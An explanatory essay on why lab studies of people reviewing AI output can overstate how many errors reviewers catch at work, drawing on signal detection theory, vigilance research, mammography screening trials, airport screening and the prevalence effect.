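# Why studies of human review of AI output can overstate how many errors people catch

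## Why can a study's detection rate differ from the rate at work?

In human review of AI output, a person checks what an AI system writes, recommends or does, and corrects or stops it where it is wrong. Hospitals, banks, public agencies and software companies use it as a safeguard. To find out how well it works, researchers usually recruit people, show them AI output that contains some errors, and count how many errors they catch. Others then quote the percentage as if it applied to the same kind of review in daily use, where the rate may be different.

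There is little reason to expect a reviewer to catch the same share of errors at work as in a study, even if she knows just as much in both settings. In a study, she might spend half an hour judging a dozen AI-written answers, each about a paragraph long, knowing that some are wrong and that the researchers will score her. At her job with an insurance company, she approves claim decisions drafted by an AI system all day, between phone calls and cases of her own. Most of the drafts are fine, and she seldom hears about it when she lets a bad one through.

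### The basic measures

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Like *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024), it treats monitoring the system as a signal detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something has gone wrong and intervenes once the evidence seems strong enough.

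Suppose a reviewer works through 100 AI outputs, 20 of which contain an error, with this result:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer approves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item contains an error | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Item is correct | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of items that contain an error, here 20%. The detection rate is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. (Medical papers call this sensitivity, and psychologists often call it the hit rate.) The other 25% is the miss rate. The false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

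A reviewer can reach a 100% detection rate by flagging everything. If 20 of 100 items contain errors, flagging all 100 catches every error but also flags the 80 correct items, so a colleague has to check them all again and the review has achieved nothing. Milder cases are harder to spot. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, gives the example of a 99% detection rate with a 58% false alarm rate, where the overseer rejects nearly every faulty recommendation but also more than half of the good ones. Because a generally suspicious overseer can catch an error by accident, the paper also uses a stricter measure, the "right-reason hit", which requires the overseer to name the criterion that the recommendation violated. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about people. Its tests of how well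 job candidates work with an AI assistant consider false alarms as well as hits, because a test that scored only hits would reward suspicion.

A reviewer's detection and false alarm rates both depend on her discriminability and her criterion. Discriminability (written d′ and pronounced "d-prime") is how well she can tell faulty items from correct ones, regardless of how readily she flags them. Her criterion is how much evidence she needs before she flags an item. Suppose her manager mentions that the firm lost a client because of the last missed error. She starts flagging anything that looks slightly odd, and on the next 100 items she catches 18 of the 20 errors and wrongly flags 20 of the 80 correct items. Her detection rate has risen from 75% to 90% and her false alarm rate from 10% to 25%. By the standard formula, her discriminability is exactly the same as before, and only her criterion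 has dropped.

A reviewer's detection rate can drop between the study and the job for two reasons. She may have become worse at seeing errors because she is tired, rushed, or lacks the information she needs. Or she may see the same faint signs of an error as before but no longer flag them. These problems call for different remedies, and a researcher can't distinguish them from detection rates alone.

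The overstatement is the detection rate in the study minus the detection rate at work. If a reviewer catches 75% of errors in the study and 45% at work (both figures are invented), the overstatement is 30 percentage points. The number of missed errors shows the effect more clearly. Suppose the reviewer's office handles 1,000 drafts a month and 20 are faulty. Based on the study, her employer would expect 5 faulty drafts to reach customers each month, but 11 would. When detection rates are high, even a small overstatement matters, because a reviewer who catches 90% of errors misses twice as many as one who catches 95%.

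Subtracting one rate from the other makes sense only if both rates refer to the same kind of error. If the researchers planted invented citations, but the errors at work are misreadings of a policy clause, the difference reflects the kind of error as much as the setting.

### What differs between a study and a job

Six differences could plausibly make the study's figure too high.

- The participant knows that she is in a study. Someone will score her answers, and the task itself all but tells her that there are errors to find. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list a feeling of accountability among the things that may make an overseer more attentive.
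- Errors are common. Researchers have to include plenty of them or they would have nothing to count: at one error per hundred items, almost nine in ten sessions of a dozen items would contain no error at all. In the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor warns that when failures are rare, operators' vigilance can decline over time.
- The session is short. Real oversight often means long stretches of passive monitoring, for which, as Gaube and colleagues note, people are poorly suited.
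- The items are short too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe what faces someone who supervises an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own: reasoning traces, plans, choices of tool and exchanges between components, all arriving faster than anyone can review them properly.
- She has nothing else to do. The user of an agent is usually trying to get a job of her own done while she approves its steps, and Mitchell and colleagues report that users who face one approval prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.
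- She has no history with the system. After months of good output a reviewer has a fair reason to look elsewhere, and Sterz and colleagues point out that shifting attention away from a reliable system is rational. If nothing bad follows for a while, the habit can harden into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

Few studies have all six features. The EDPS recounts a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment was closer to real work than most because the reviewers were specialists working in their own field. But 50 images is a small batch, and the radiologists presumably knew that someone would check their answers.

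Some workplaces add pressures that an experimenter is unlikely to think of including. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records against welfare claims, employees were formally responsible for reviewing the automated debt notices. Many processed the notices without proper review because they worked under performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. A laboratory test might have found that these employees were good at spotting bad notices, but it would have been a poor guide to how many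 they stopped at work.

### Why the number matters

Legislators have built human review into the rules for AI. Sterz and colleagues cite researcher Ben Green's survey of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found calls to limit fully automated decisions and preserve human discretion. The most detailed requirement is in the EU's AI Act. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's published text, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to detect anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too readily on automated output), and disregard, override or stop the system. *Article 26* of the same text requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

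These duties are not yet in force. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed both sets of rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Annex III rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026.

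Neither article sets a minimum detection rate, which leaves open how a company would show that its oversight is effective. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect practice to fall between two extremes. One is a checklist of whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias. A checklist is cheap, but a company could tick every box while its overseers miss errors. The other extreme is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time and testers record whether the overseers detect faulty outputs and correctly override them.

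The empirical test addresses the right question, but it costs much more and is still a study. If a company runs it in one afternoon, with short items and many errors, any of the six differences above could distort the detection rate, and a regulator may then accept the safeguard based on that rate.

The problem grows when a second reviewer is supposed to catch what the first one missed. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the organisation acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. If each of them catches 75% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, about 6% of false matches get past both. If each really catches 45%, the figure is about 30%. A 30-point overstatement for one person has turned into a fivefold error about the pair. (Two colleagues with the same training who look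 at the same screen will probably make some of the same mistakes, so both figures are likely too low.)

### Why an approval rate can't settle it

Organisations often already know what share of AI outputs their reviewers accept in real work. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says such agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about how much independent judgement the officers exercised.

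Those doubts are reasonable, and the 95% approval rate can't resolve them because it is consistent with very different detection rates. Suppose officers follow 95 of 100 recommendations and override 5. If 5 recommendations were wrong and the officers overrode those 5, they caught every error. If 5 were wrong and the officers overrode 5 others, they caught none. If 20 were wrong and all 5 overrides were among them, they caught 25%. Similarly, the share of actions that programmers approve when a coding agent asks for permission doesn't show what share of errors they catch.

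A low approval rate is also poor evidence of how many errors a reviewer catches, since she can reject many correct items while approving faulty ones. To calculate a detection rate, someone has to establish which items were wrong without relying on the reviewer's verdict. This is hard in ordinary work because nobody else has noticed most of the errors she missed.

### The gap can run in either direction

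The six factors on the list all tend to make a study's detection rate higher than the rate at work, but other differences can make it lower. Sterz and colleagues include domain expertise, training and motivation among the things that help an overseer, and workers may have more of these than study participants. An experienced claims handler has all the files, knows which kinds of claim tend to go wrong, and can ask a colleague. A volunteer who judges unfamiliar material for a small fee has none of these advantages and may mainly want to finish. Researchers may also pick unusually subtle errors so that the task isn't too easy. If participants catch 50% of errors and staff catch 70%, the study understates the rate at work by 20 percentage points, and an employer who trusted it would undervalue the review.

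Even a single condition can both help and hinder review. Accountability may sharpen a reviewer's attention, but Sterz and colleagues also describe an overseer who must file a report each time she overrides the system. She notices an error but lets the output stand because she doubts she could justify the change.

Educational testing has long had a way to handle this kind of uncertainty. Peh and colleagues follow the measurement theorist Kane in treating the use of a test score as a chain of separate inferences: from a performance to a score, from the score to other tasks of the same kind, from those tasks to performance in the real domain, and from there to a decision. Each inference rests on assumptions that need their own evidence. Choosing the items well, scoring them correctly and getting the same detection rate in repeated studies supports only the first two inferences. The third, to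 real work, requires measuring detection at work or in conditions close enough that the remaining differences are small.

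## Do reviewers catch fewer errors the longer they work?

The insurance reviewer approves claim drafts all day, but a study of her work might last half an hour. If people miss more errors the longer they work, the study tests her near her best and overstates how many errors she catches in the afternoon. Psychologists call a fall in detection over time on a monitoring task a vigilance decrement. They have known about it since the Second World War and have reproduced it in many laboratory experiments. Whether it affects skilled people in their ordinary work is less clear, and the few large studies of this question found little or no decrement.

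### The clock test

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators, because wartime operators had begun to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. His experiment, published in 1948, reduced the job to little more than watching. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes a 6-inch pointer that moved in a circle over a plain white surface. It moved the same distance every second but occasionally skipped a step, and the participant had to report every skip.

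Skips on the Mackworth clock were rare. Shalev gives 12 in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 in half an hour, so at most one movement in a hundred was a skip. Each lasted only a moment, so anyone who glanced away at the wrong time missed it.

Some participants watched for two hours without a break. Their detection dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low until the end. Others worked for two half-hour periods with a half-hour break in between, and the break restored their performance completely.

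Mackworth also tried two variations on the two-hour watch. In one, participants also had to wait for a telephone message. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour, urging them to try harder. In the other, participants knew to expect more skips while a second board showed an aircraft in a supposed danger zone, but this had no effect.

The phone call can't have rested anyone's eyes, so participants could presumably still see the skips they had been failing to report.

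*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research and reproduces curves from three early laboratories. Within two hours, detection fell from about 85% to about 75% in one laboratory and from around 70% to slightly above 50% in the other two. A researcher who had tested the same people for only 20 minutes would have overstated their later detection rate by 10 to 20 percentage points.

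### Speed and memory load

Many of these experiments recorded only how many signals people caught, which leaves open whether people had become worse at telling signals from non-signals. In 1995, See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of studies that had measured this ability, called discriminability. According to Klein and Feltmate, the meta-analysis covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published from 1980 to 1992. To compare very different tasks, See and colleagues took the drop in discriminability from the first period of the watch to the last in each condition and divided it by a measure of the scatter in the data. The average drop was 0.73 on this scale, and discriminability fell in the vast majority of conditions.

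How much it fell depended on the event rate, which is the number of items per minute, including harmless ones. The size of the drop also depended on whether people had to judge each item from memory. In an experiment by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman, some participants heard bursts of noise and had to notice when one contained a tone, so everything they needed was in the sound itself. Others heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder, so they had to compare each tone with their memory of the usual one. The drop also depended on whether the signals were sensory, such as a change in brightness or loudness, or symbolic, such as a particular digit.

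The effect of a faster rate depended on the type of signal and on whether people had to judge it from memory. For sensory signals judged from memory, the predicted drop rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest, 60 items a minute. For symbols that people could judge without memory, it rose from near zero to about 0.5. For symbols judged from memory and sensory signals judged without it, a faster rate slightly reduced the predicted drop.

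AI-written text is symbolic. A reviewer has to rely on memory when she checks claim decisions against a policy manual she read last year, but much less when she compares an AI-written summary with the source document beside it. The meta-analysis is a weak basis for predicting performance on either task, because the slowest tasks it covered presented about five items a minute, and reading a claim letter takes longer than 12 seconds. Someone approving a coding agent's one-line commands might well work that fast.

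### Why detection might fall

Psychologists have proposed many explanations, and three of them matter most for human review.

On the resource account, sustained attention is hard work that uses up a limited supply. As the supply runs down, the reviewer gets worse at telling faulty items from correct ones. On the underload account the task is too dull to hold her, so her mind wanders and for short stretches she isn't really looking. The third possibility is that she looks and sees as well as before but demands more evidence before she flags anything. One reason might be that people start out expecting more signals than there are. Craig, who analysed 30 published studies in 1978, found strong support for the idea that observers respond too often at first and then adjust to how rare the signals really are. (Rarity has effects of its own on detection, whatever the length of the session.)

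| Account | Discriminability (d′) | False alarms | Where the decline should be worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Falls | Hold steady or rise | Fast, demanding tasks |
| Underload and mind-wandering | Unchanged while she is looking, but the measured value falls | Fall | Slow, monotonous tasks |
| Stricter criterion | Unchanged | Fall | Tasks with fewer signals than she expected |

Mind-wandering can look like a drop in sensitivity or a shift in criterion. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of correct items. Later in the day, she approves a quarter of the items without taking them in, so she catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 7.5% of correct items. By the standard formula, her d′ has dropped from 2.1 to 1.7 and her criterion for flagging errors has become stricter, even though she is as accurate as before on the items she actually reads.

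Very rare false alarms create a second problem. Suppose a reviewer only becomes stricter about what she flags, and her detection rate falls from 80% in her first half hour to 63% in her second. She wrongly flags none of 100 correct items in each period. Because her false alarm rate can't drop below zero, the researcher enters the same value for both periods and calculates that d′ has fallen by about 0.5.

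Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that much of the evidence for falling discriminability comes from this floor effect. They asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in words for animals without four legs to provoke more false alarms. When they analysed only the real targets and these lures, they still found a stricter criterion but no loss of discriminability. Other psychologists objected the following year that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the literature, and Klein and Feltmate agree. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani used a method that separates lower discriminability, a stricter criterion and more lapses, and found evidence for all three at once.

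The criterion shift is the most reliable of these effects. In Parasuraman's experiment, detections and false alarms both declined in all four conditions, but discriminability fell only when people had to judge fast tones from memory. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) used another laboratory task and reached the conclusion in their title, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*.

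A break should help a reviewer whose attention has declined. If she has only started to require stronger evidence before flagging an item, a break may lead her to flag more items again. Whether she then catches more errors depends on how many of the items she had stopped flagging were faulty.

### A million women's mammograms

In 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the early research that detection declined when signals were brief, but not when they stayed in view. Later work on long shifts often overlooked this distinction. The skip in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the person reading it has decided.

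Breast screening is a good place to test this. In England, two experts examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work through the women in batches, and very few of the women have cancer. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, reasoned that if both experts read a batch in the same order, both would be least vigilant for the same women. If one read it backwards, at least one expert would be fairly fresh for each woman. They planned a trial in which software randomly assigned each batch to one of four arrangements: both experts forwards, both backwards, only the first backwards, or only the second backwards. An expert reading backwards therefore couldn't tell whether her colleague was doing the same.

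*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), a trial of 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres, reported that reading in opposite orders made no difference. The experts found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% in the same order. They showed no vigilance decrement that reversing the order could offset. An expert's chance of finding a cancer was nearly identical at the first case and the fortieth, though the share of women the expert wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% at the fortieth case.

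But the batches may have been too short to show the full decline. Forty cases take 20 to 30 minutes, and in the laboratory the decline is usually complete only after 25 to 35 minutes. The team also didn't yet know which cancers the experts had missed, because those are found only when a woman develops symptoms.

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) dealt with both problems. They used the computer's time stamps to join batches that an expert had read consecutively, and counted a break only when the expert entered no decision for 20 minutes. This gave them runs of up to 200 women, which took most experts more than two hours. They also included cancers that doctors diagnosed from symptoms within three years of screening. The analysis covered 1,069,566 women and 360 experts. Screening found 8,761 cancers, and another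 2,046 appeared later.

Over 200 consecutive cases, the experts' detection rate showed no significant change, but the share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case, 3.69% at the 100th and 3.24% at the 200th. Their average time per woman also fell by a quarter, from 73.7 seconds to 55.1. Nearly all the women they stopped recalling were healthy, so their overall accuracy improved. Discriminability stayed about the same and the criterion became stricter, which fits the third account in the table but not the first.

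The finding of "no significant change" is compatible with either no decline or a modest one. For every five further cases, the odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of roughly 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The data do rule out anything like the collapse that a reader of the clock experiments might have expected.

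### How the reversed order ruled out confounding

These were records of ordinary work, so something other than time on task could have caused the drop in recalls. For example, if women with suspicious-looking mammograms tended to come early in a batch, recalls would fall during the batch even if the experts' judgment stayed the same.

The trial made it possible to check whether differences between the women caused this pattern, because in half of the batches the two experts read the same women's cases in opposite orders. If the women had caused it, the expert who read in reverse would have reached the suspicious cases last, and her recall rate would have risen through the batch. It fell for both experts, so the cause had to be how long each had been reading.

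Differences between the experts could also have produced the pattern. Those who choose long sessions might be quick readers who recall few women, and they would make up most of the data at the 150th case. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis with two different minimum session lengths and found the same decline in recalls and reading time both times.

The results might not hold for a reviewer whose shift ends at a fixed time, because the experts could stop or take breaks when they liked. An expert who felt tired at the 80th case may have stopped there and contributed nothing to the figures for the 150th.

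Unexpectedly, experts also recalled more women after a break but did not find noticeably more cancers. After more than eight hours away from reading, their recall rate started at about 5% and fell to 3.5% by the 200th case. When shorter breaks also counted as a fresh start, the starting rate was about 4.7%. Some screening programmes limit reading sessions, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting experts choose how long to read.

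### The same profession in a laboratory

*Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, which Taylor-Phillips had published with Elze and colleagues ten years earlier (2014), gave a different impression. It re-analysed six experiments in which radiologists and other trained readers examined sets of medical images with many abnormal cases. The detection rate for lung nodules fell by 41 percentage points over 100 chest CT scans and by 8 points over 100 chest X-rays. Detection did not change significantly in sets of 50 mammograms, and it rose by 15 points in sets of 27.

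The CT experiment was the most like Mackworth's clock, because the display scrolled through each scan's 20 sections at a fixed speed and readers couldn't linger over a doubtful spot. But the CT experiment also had the longest sessions and the most images per case, and the six experiments differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of pacing. Someone who used it to predict performance in English breast screening would have expected radiologists to miss a large share of abnormalities by the end of a long session, and would have been badly wrong. A laboratory study of long sessions can therefore understate how well people do at work.

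### Norway's small decline

Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, studied the same question in Norway's screening programme, using 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists between 2012 and 2018. They did find a decline in detection. Radiologists correctly flagged 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the 10th case in a batch, 3.9 at the 60th and 3.7 at the 150th. The detection rates estimated by the statistical model at those three points were 88.6%, 87.7% and 85.9%. Between the 10th case and the 150th, false alarms also fell, from 5.4% of readings to 4.3%, and the typical reading time dropped from 35 seconds to 23.

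The radiologists' ability to tell cancers from other cases barely changed, since the standard formula applied to the Norwegian percentages gives a discriminability (d′) of about 2.8 at both the 10th and the 150th case. They had become stricter about flagging cases, and this time they raised many fewer false alarms but also missed a few more real cancers.

As experts became stricter about recalling women, they missed more cancers in Norway but not, as far as anyone could tell, in England. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that becoming stricter does more harm in some places than in others. An expert who recalls women on very faint signs can become stricter and mostly drop healthy women, but if she starts out stricter, the next cases she drops are more likely to include cancers. English experts also spent longer on each case, so they could speed up with less risk. But the two studies may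 not disagree. By the 200th case, the Norwegian rate of correctly flagged cancers had fallen by about 10%, which is well within the range compatible with the English results.

The Norwegian study has weaknesses that the English one avoids. It counted a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had flagged it, so it left out cancers that both overlooked, and the true detection rates must be lower than 86% to 89%. It also didn't reverse the order of the cases. Radiologists sometimes seem to have read suspicious cases first because a colleague had alerted them. Backmann and colleagues excluded the first three cases of each batch for this reason, but the practice could have affected later ones.

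Even if the measured decline is real, it is small. A researcher who used these radiologists' detection rate on their 10th case to estimate their rate on the 150th would overstate it by less than three percentage points. A decline of that size could still mean many missed cancers across a national programme.

### Baggage screeners under pressure

Airport security screeners are under pressure to work quickly when passengers are queuing. European rules limit continuous screening of X-ray images to 20 minutes. But Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found no decline in performance among professional screeners over a simulated 60-minute session, with or without breaks.

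*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study at an international airport. In one group, 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others worked for about 20. The airport's system measured detection during normal work by projecting pictures of weapons and other threats onto X-ray images of real bags and recording whether the screener noticed them. Average detection was almost the same in the two groups, at 85.5% and 85.7%.

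Among screeners who worked the longer sessions, detection held steady when the number of bags per minute was low or average. It fell over time only when the number was high, as it was for about 15% of images. Buser and colleagues cite a similar result from Meuter and Lacherez (2016). When screeners examined more than 5.4 images a minute, their detection rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, but it didn't drop at slower rates.

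This counts against the underload account, which predicts the steepest decline on quiet shifts. The resource account fits better because it predicts a decline at high load, but it doesn't explain why the screeners also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. Buser and colleagues prefer Rubinstein's 2020 theory that people save effort by working faster and reporting fewer targets. This theory would also describe the mammography experts.

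The evidence is imperfect because the researchers measured load by how many images a screener examined per minute, which partly depends on the screener. Someone in a hurry examines more bags and probably misses more threats, even if the queue is no longer than usual. The airport also couldn't record which rejected bags were harmless, so the researchers couldn't calculate a true false alarm rate or separate discriminability from criterion. Screeners could also end a session when they felt tired. Differences between individual screeners mattered far more than time and load together.

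### Which of these tasks is AI review like?

The clock and much AI review are both monotonous, but monotony can't be the whole explanation. The trial's protocol also describes reading mammograms as repetitive and often intellectually unchallenging, yet the English experts kept finding cancers at about the same rate for two hours. Who sets the pace and how long an error stays visible seem to be more promising explanations.

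A claims reviewer with a queue of AI-written drafts is much like an expert reading mammograms. Each draft stays on her screen until she decides, so she can reread a paragraph, look up a policy or take a break. Code review usually works the same way. A claims reviewer who has to meet a quota is more like a baggage screener on a busy morning, and she may well catch fewer errors as her shift goes on.

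Someone who watches an AI agent work in real time is closer to Mackworth's participants. The agent sets the speed at which its steps scroll past, and a wrong step is visible for a few seconds among hundreds of ordinary ones. The agent may carry it out before she understands it. A prompt that makes the agent wait for her approval lets her control the pace again, at least in principle. People block fewer actions as long coding sessions go on, but growing trust in the agent could explain this as easily as tiredness.

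In England, expert mammogram readers must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and their centres keep auditing their results. Few people who check AI output have comparable practice or feedback, so comparing them with mammogram readers overstates their expertise. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues expect their 2024 findings to apply mainly to self-paced work in radiology and pathology.

Haste may also do more harm when people review text than when they read medical images. An experienced radiologist can tell within a fraction of a second that something about an image is wrong, and then knows where to look. That may be why the English experts could cut their time by a quarter with so little loss of accuracy. A false sentence on page three of a report gives no such overall impression. A reviewer who cuts her reading time by a quarter probably has to skim or skip some sentences, and she'll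 miss any errors in the ones she skips.

If reviewers set their own pace and the output stays visible, a short session is probably one of the smaller reasons a study would overstate their detection rate. If the machine sets the pace, a 20-minute test could end before most of the decline in detection has happened, and researchers would need to test people for well over half an hour to see it.

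## Why are rare errors missed more often than common ones?

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It matters here because a researcher might plant an error in every fifth item of a study, whereas the insurance office in the earlier example has 20 faulty drafts in 1,000. Nearly all the evidence for the effect comes from people looking for something in a picture.

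### Tools in a cluttered picture

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The objects overlapped, as they do in an X-ray of a suitcase. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). They also raised fewer false alarms.

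Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that the team began with volunteers instead of radiologists because the experiment needed so many images. At 1% prevalence, someone who looks at 2,000 pictures sees only 20 tools, and a radiologist might read thousands of images in a year but not in an afternoon. Researchers have since found that cervical smear readers, newly trained airport screeners, and radiologists in a working mammography clinic also miss rare targets more often than common ones.

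A reviewer who sees many errors can still miss a rare kind. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. Similarly, reviewers of an AI system that often invents citations could miss the one draft in a thousand in which it reverses the meaning of a policy clause.

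### Stopping sooner and demanding more evidence

Haste does not seem to fully explain why people miss rare errors. Someone who answers "nothing here" 99 times out of 100 could get quick at it and give the same answer the hundredth time before looking properly. If people simply rush whichever answer they give most often, they should also rush "yes" when most items contain a target. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested this by having people search bags, 98% of which contained a target. People raised more false alarms, but their "yes" answers were no faster, and they became much slower to declare a bag empty.

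In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The observers' criterion and the time they took to stop searching a bag with no target changed with prevalence, but their discriminability and the time they took to report a target did not.

Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that when targets are rare, searchers demand more evidence before accepting an object as a target, and they give up sooner. In their model, which *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* calls the multiple decision model, the searcher picks out an object that resembles the target and decides whether it is one. If she decides it is, she reports it. If not, she either moves on to another object or gives up and answers "nothing here". She can therefore miss a rare target because she looked at it and dismissed it, or because she gave up before reaching it.

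Psychologists still disagree about how much each part contributes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) deals with searches in which the display keeps changing and the observer keeps watching. Giving up early can't explain the misses there, so they must come from the stricter standard for each object. Someone who watches an AI agent's steps scroll past is in a similar position. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on 60 people who searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. If they are right, many reviewers miss a rare error because they aren't paying attention when it appears, not because they have become stricter.

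The pattern is clearer than its cause. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low prevalence, usually 2% to 5%, and one near 50%. Observers were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift may well be smaller, since small experiments reported the largest effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

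### How strict should a reviewer be?

Becoming stricter when errors are rare can be perfectly rational, and signal detection theory gives a formula for how strict to be. It starts from the reviewer's two rates. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, use the standard definitions:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

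Here c is the criterion, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1. The reviewer leans towards approving items if c is positive and towards flagging them if c is negative.

For the reviewer in the first example, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(10%) is −1.28, so her d′ was 1.96 and her criterion was 0.30. After her manager mentioned the lost client, her criterion fell to −0.30.

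To find the best criterion, c, suppose that each item gives the reviewer a certain amount of evidence that it is wrong. The evidence follows a bell curve centered on −d′/2 for correct items and an equally wide curve centered on +d′/2 for faulty ones. She flags an item when the evidence exceeds c.

At evidence level x, the curve for faulty items is e^(d′x) times as high as the curve for correct ones. She should flag the item if the expected cost of approving it is greater than the expected cost of flagging it. Writing p for prevalence, that means:

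p × e^(d′x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Solving for x gives the point at which she should start to flag:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss]

Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2, and let a miss and a false alarm cost the same.

1. At 50% prevalence, (1 − p)/p is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so her best criterion is 0.
2. The average faulty item gives evidence of +1, which is one standard deviation above that criterion. About 84% of faulty items exceed it, so she catches 84% of errors.
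3. At 1% prevalence, (1 − p)/p is 99. The logarithm of 99 is 4.60, and dividing by 2 gives a best criterion of 2.30.
4. That is 1.30 standard deviations above the average faulty item. Only about 10% of faulty items exceed it, so she catches 10% of errors.

| Prevalence | Best criterion | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
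| 2% | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. A researcher who tested her with errors in 50% of items would find that she catches 84% of them, but she would catch 10% for an employer with one error per hundred items.

When 1% of items contain errors, the ideal reviewer misses nine errors in ten because doing so minimizes her total mistakes. Out of 10,000 items, she misses 90 errors and wrongly flags about 5 correct items, which makes about 95 mistakes. If she had kept the criterion that suited 50% prevalence, she would have missed only 16 errors but wrongly flagged about 1,570 correct items. Someone who approved everything without reading it would make 100 mistakes, only about 5 more than the ideal reviewer. So if a miss is no worse than a false alarm, there is little point in having her review these items.

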